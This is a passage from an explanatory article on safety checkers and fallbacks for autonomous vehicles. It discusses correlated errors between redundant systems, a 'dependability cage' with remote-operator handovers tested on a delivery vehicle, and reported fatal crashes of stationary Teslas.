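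Tesla and Wayve have disclosed less about any separate checker. The duplicate processing logic on Tesla's chip isn't one, because both copies run the same weights and will compute the same wrong features from a washed-out image. Wayve describes its system as end-to-end, which neither confirms nor rules out a second system that checks the planned paths.

### Why separate systems fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently, as engineers had hoped. Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs.

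The versions were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

Redundancy was still worth having. Calculated from the published counts, a majority vote among three versions would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version, on average. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed about 600 times less often. An engineer who multiplied the failure probabilities would therefore have overestimated the benefit of voting by a factor of more than 30.

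Neural networks can be much more alike than those programs. The two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared were each wrong on 21.7 per cent of images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 4.7 per cent. But their answers differed on only 10.4 per cent of images, so both must have been wrong on at least 16.5 per cent. This means that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

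Those two networks had the same design and training data, but networks from different suppliers may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Driving networks may behave differently, but the result is a reason to measure the correlation between two channels before claiming credit for both.

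Besides shared cameras, training drives and encoders, shared labels can make two channels fail together. If the same labelling software prepares the training data for both, both can learn its mistakes. For example, if the software regularly fails to draw boxes around people sitting on the kerb, two networks with nothing else in common would learn to treat those people as background.

Labels are probably the easiest shared cause to overlook, because they don't appear in a diagram of the car. If the evaluation data is missing the same boxes, both networks are scored as correct when they miss those people, and the measured correlation between their errors will be too low. As the common-cause calculation showed, even a small share of joint failures can outweigh all the independent ones.

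### The cage and the delivery van

A checker can avoid many of these shared causes by being crude. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a *dependability cage* on an automated delivery vehicle. The cage uses the vehicle's speed and wheel angle to calculate a safe zone around its path, then counts the lidar points inside that zone. If there are more than a set number, it triggers an emergency stop without identifying the object. A second check measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor.

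The cage doesn't use the driving software's internal features, so an error in those features can't directly cause an error in the cage. The vehicle in this study had modular driving software, but the same cage could run alongside an end-to-end network. If both used the same lidar, a lidar failure would affect both.

After a stop, control passes to a person at a remote control centre. The vehicle has four modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. In limited mode the software drives but keeps a smaller safety distance, while the operator watches live sensor data and can stop the vehicle. The delivery scenario included three handovers:

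| What happened | What the cage did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles narrowed the road | emergency stop | switched to limited mode until the vehicle was through |
| A person played with a ball in the road | emergency stop | waited, then restored full autonomy |
| Something covered the camera | emergency stop | asked the delivery worker to clear the lens |

Once the vehicle had passed the obstacles on the narrow road, it sent the operator a request to return to full autonomy, which the operator had to confirm. A person therefore takes responsibility for the smaller margin and decides when the normal one applies again. This arrangement fits German law, which since 2021 has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a technical supervisor can stop them or authorise particular manoeuvres.

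The team built the rules for switching modes as a *state machine*, a list of modes with the conditions for moving between them. Software can check such a list exhaustively, which nobody can do with a driving network. The proof covers the switching logic and assumes negligible delays in the sensors and the radio link. With half a second of delay, a vehicle at 10 metres per second would travel 5 metres before an operator's command took effect. The proof also doesn't cover whether the lidar will return enough points from a thin or dark object.

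Aniculaesei and colleagues ran the scenario with a one-eighth-scale model car, then tested the cage on PLUTO, a full-sized electric vehicle, on a track in Brunswick, Germany. PLUTO's lidars produced far more data, sunlight added noise, and the different vehicle dynamics changed the safe zone, so the team had to collect new driving data and filter out ghost points. Even a simple checker needs tuning for each vehicle, and filtering out too many points could remove a real obstacle.

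PLUTO then drove towards a stationary object at between 5 and 20 metres per second. The cage detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". If braking began at that point, PLUTO would have hit the object, because a vehicle decelerating at 7 metres per second squared needs 1.8 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and 28.6 metres from 20 metres per second. The quoted phrase may instead mean that PLUTO came to rest a metre short. In another test, the team put a translucent bag over the camera, and the cage requested a stop.

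The qualitative evaluation shows that the handovers can work in a few prepared situations, but it gives no rate of missed obstacles or unnecessary stops. The team plans to measure performance over more scenarios and wants the vehicle to steer gently around a static obstacle under supervision, without first making an emergency stop.

### Is stopping safe?

An emergency stop had almost no downside in the delivery trials because no vehicles were approaching from behind at motorway speed, but on a motorway it can kill the people in the car.

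Two fatal crashes in the United States in October 2025 involved Teslas that were stationary in traffic lanes. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the first. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. An articulated lorry tried to avoid it, clipped its rear and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry, and its 43-year-old driver died. The highway patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped.

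The second crash happened on 31 October, just after 3 am. Another 2020 Model 3 had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a Ford pickup struck it across the whole rear. The driver died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

The link to driver assistance became public only at the end of August 2026, when Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US regulator. It matched the Florida crash by place, car model, month and time. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla redacted the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether the cars were running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

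This evidence doesn't establish a cause. Electrek suggests *phantom braking*, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, or a medical emergency, with the system holding the car in place. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds the possibility that the drivers fell asleep and the software stopped the cars in response. The reporting rule covers any crash in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so engagement alone doesn't show that the software stopped the car.

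The possible explanations would call for different repairs. If the cars braked for obstacles that weren't there, perception or planning failed, and engineers should prevent the stop. If the drivers had become unresponsive, stopping may have been the intended fallback, and engineers should change where the car stops. Only the redacted data could be used to determine which happened. European records may not help either. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

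Continuing to drive can be just as bad. Digital Trends describes a crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove through cones and flares at a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators haven't independently confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, it would have been much better for the system to stop before the cones.

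A lane is a poor place for a car to wait because vehicles behind it can need a long distance to stop. A lorry travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) needs about 128 metres if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The driver must also realise within that distance that the car ahead isn't moving.

The car has to compare the risk of stopping where it is with the risk of driving to the hard shoulder. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stopped car has a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of being hit from behind and help takes 20 minutes, a total risk of about 2 per cent. If the damaged system has a 0.5 per cent chance of crashing on the way to the shoulder, the car should keep going. If its encoder has failed so badly that the chance is 10 per cent, the car should stop where it is. To reach the shoulder, it needs a fallback that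 can at least find the lane edge and detect other traffic, preferably with its own encoder.

The same comparison should include unnecessary stops. When an alarm triggers an emergency stop, every false alarm leaves a stationary car on the road, so the right alarm threshold may differ between a motorway and a quiet street.

### Does a simple fallback hold the car back?

A checker that rejects every plan it can't verify limits the whole system to the situations its rules cover. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, an end-to-end network might have learned what the gesture means, but a checker with a rule about red lights will keep the car stopped. A similar problem happened on the narrow road in the delivery trials, where the vehicle could get through but the cage's distance rule stopped it until a person relaxed the rule. As the planner becomes more capable, such a checker could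 block good decisions more often.

In the Simplex design, the checker only has to establish that the fallback could still keep the car safe if the plan is wrong, not that the plan is right. A car that creeps past the red light at 2 metres per second can stop within about 30 centimetres once the brakes are on. A checker based on stopping distance could allow this without recognising the gesture, but one based on traffic rules couldn't.

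A person can also make the exception, as the remote operator did, but this takes staff. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every two hours, about 17 operators are busy at any moment, and a storm that disrupts many checkers at once could require far more.

A worse fallback may also matter little if the system rarely uses it. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a payment company's fraud detection. When some of the input data is missing, the company switches to a model trained without it. The worst of these models scored about 9 per cent lower than the main one on a measure of how well a model detects fraud. The last resort, a small model built into the application, scored 58 per cent lower, but it handled less than 0.00001 per cent of the volume.

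Polleti and colleagues argue that such a fallback is more predictable than a robust main model, because engineers can measure its performance before the failure happens. That argument also applies to cars, but a car fallback's errors may not be acceptable just because it is rarely used. A payment company can put a price on one missed fraud and average it over millions of payments, whereas a car is likely to need its fallback in the hardest driving conditions, such as snow, glare or dense traffic, when a minute of poor driving can be fatal.

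Neither reply solves the problem of the unseen pedestrian. The checker has to detect a person to reject a smooth path through them, and it has to tell people from plastic bags to avoid stopping for every bag. Each improvement makes the checker more like a second driving network, with its own training data and learned features. An AI-based validator like Waymo's can recognize more than a distance rule can, but engineers can't check it exhaustively the way they can check a short list of modes. The cage's lidar count needs no training to react to a child in the road, but it might also stop the car for a large piece of cardboard on a motorway.
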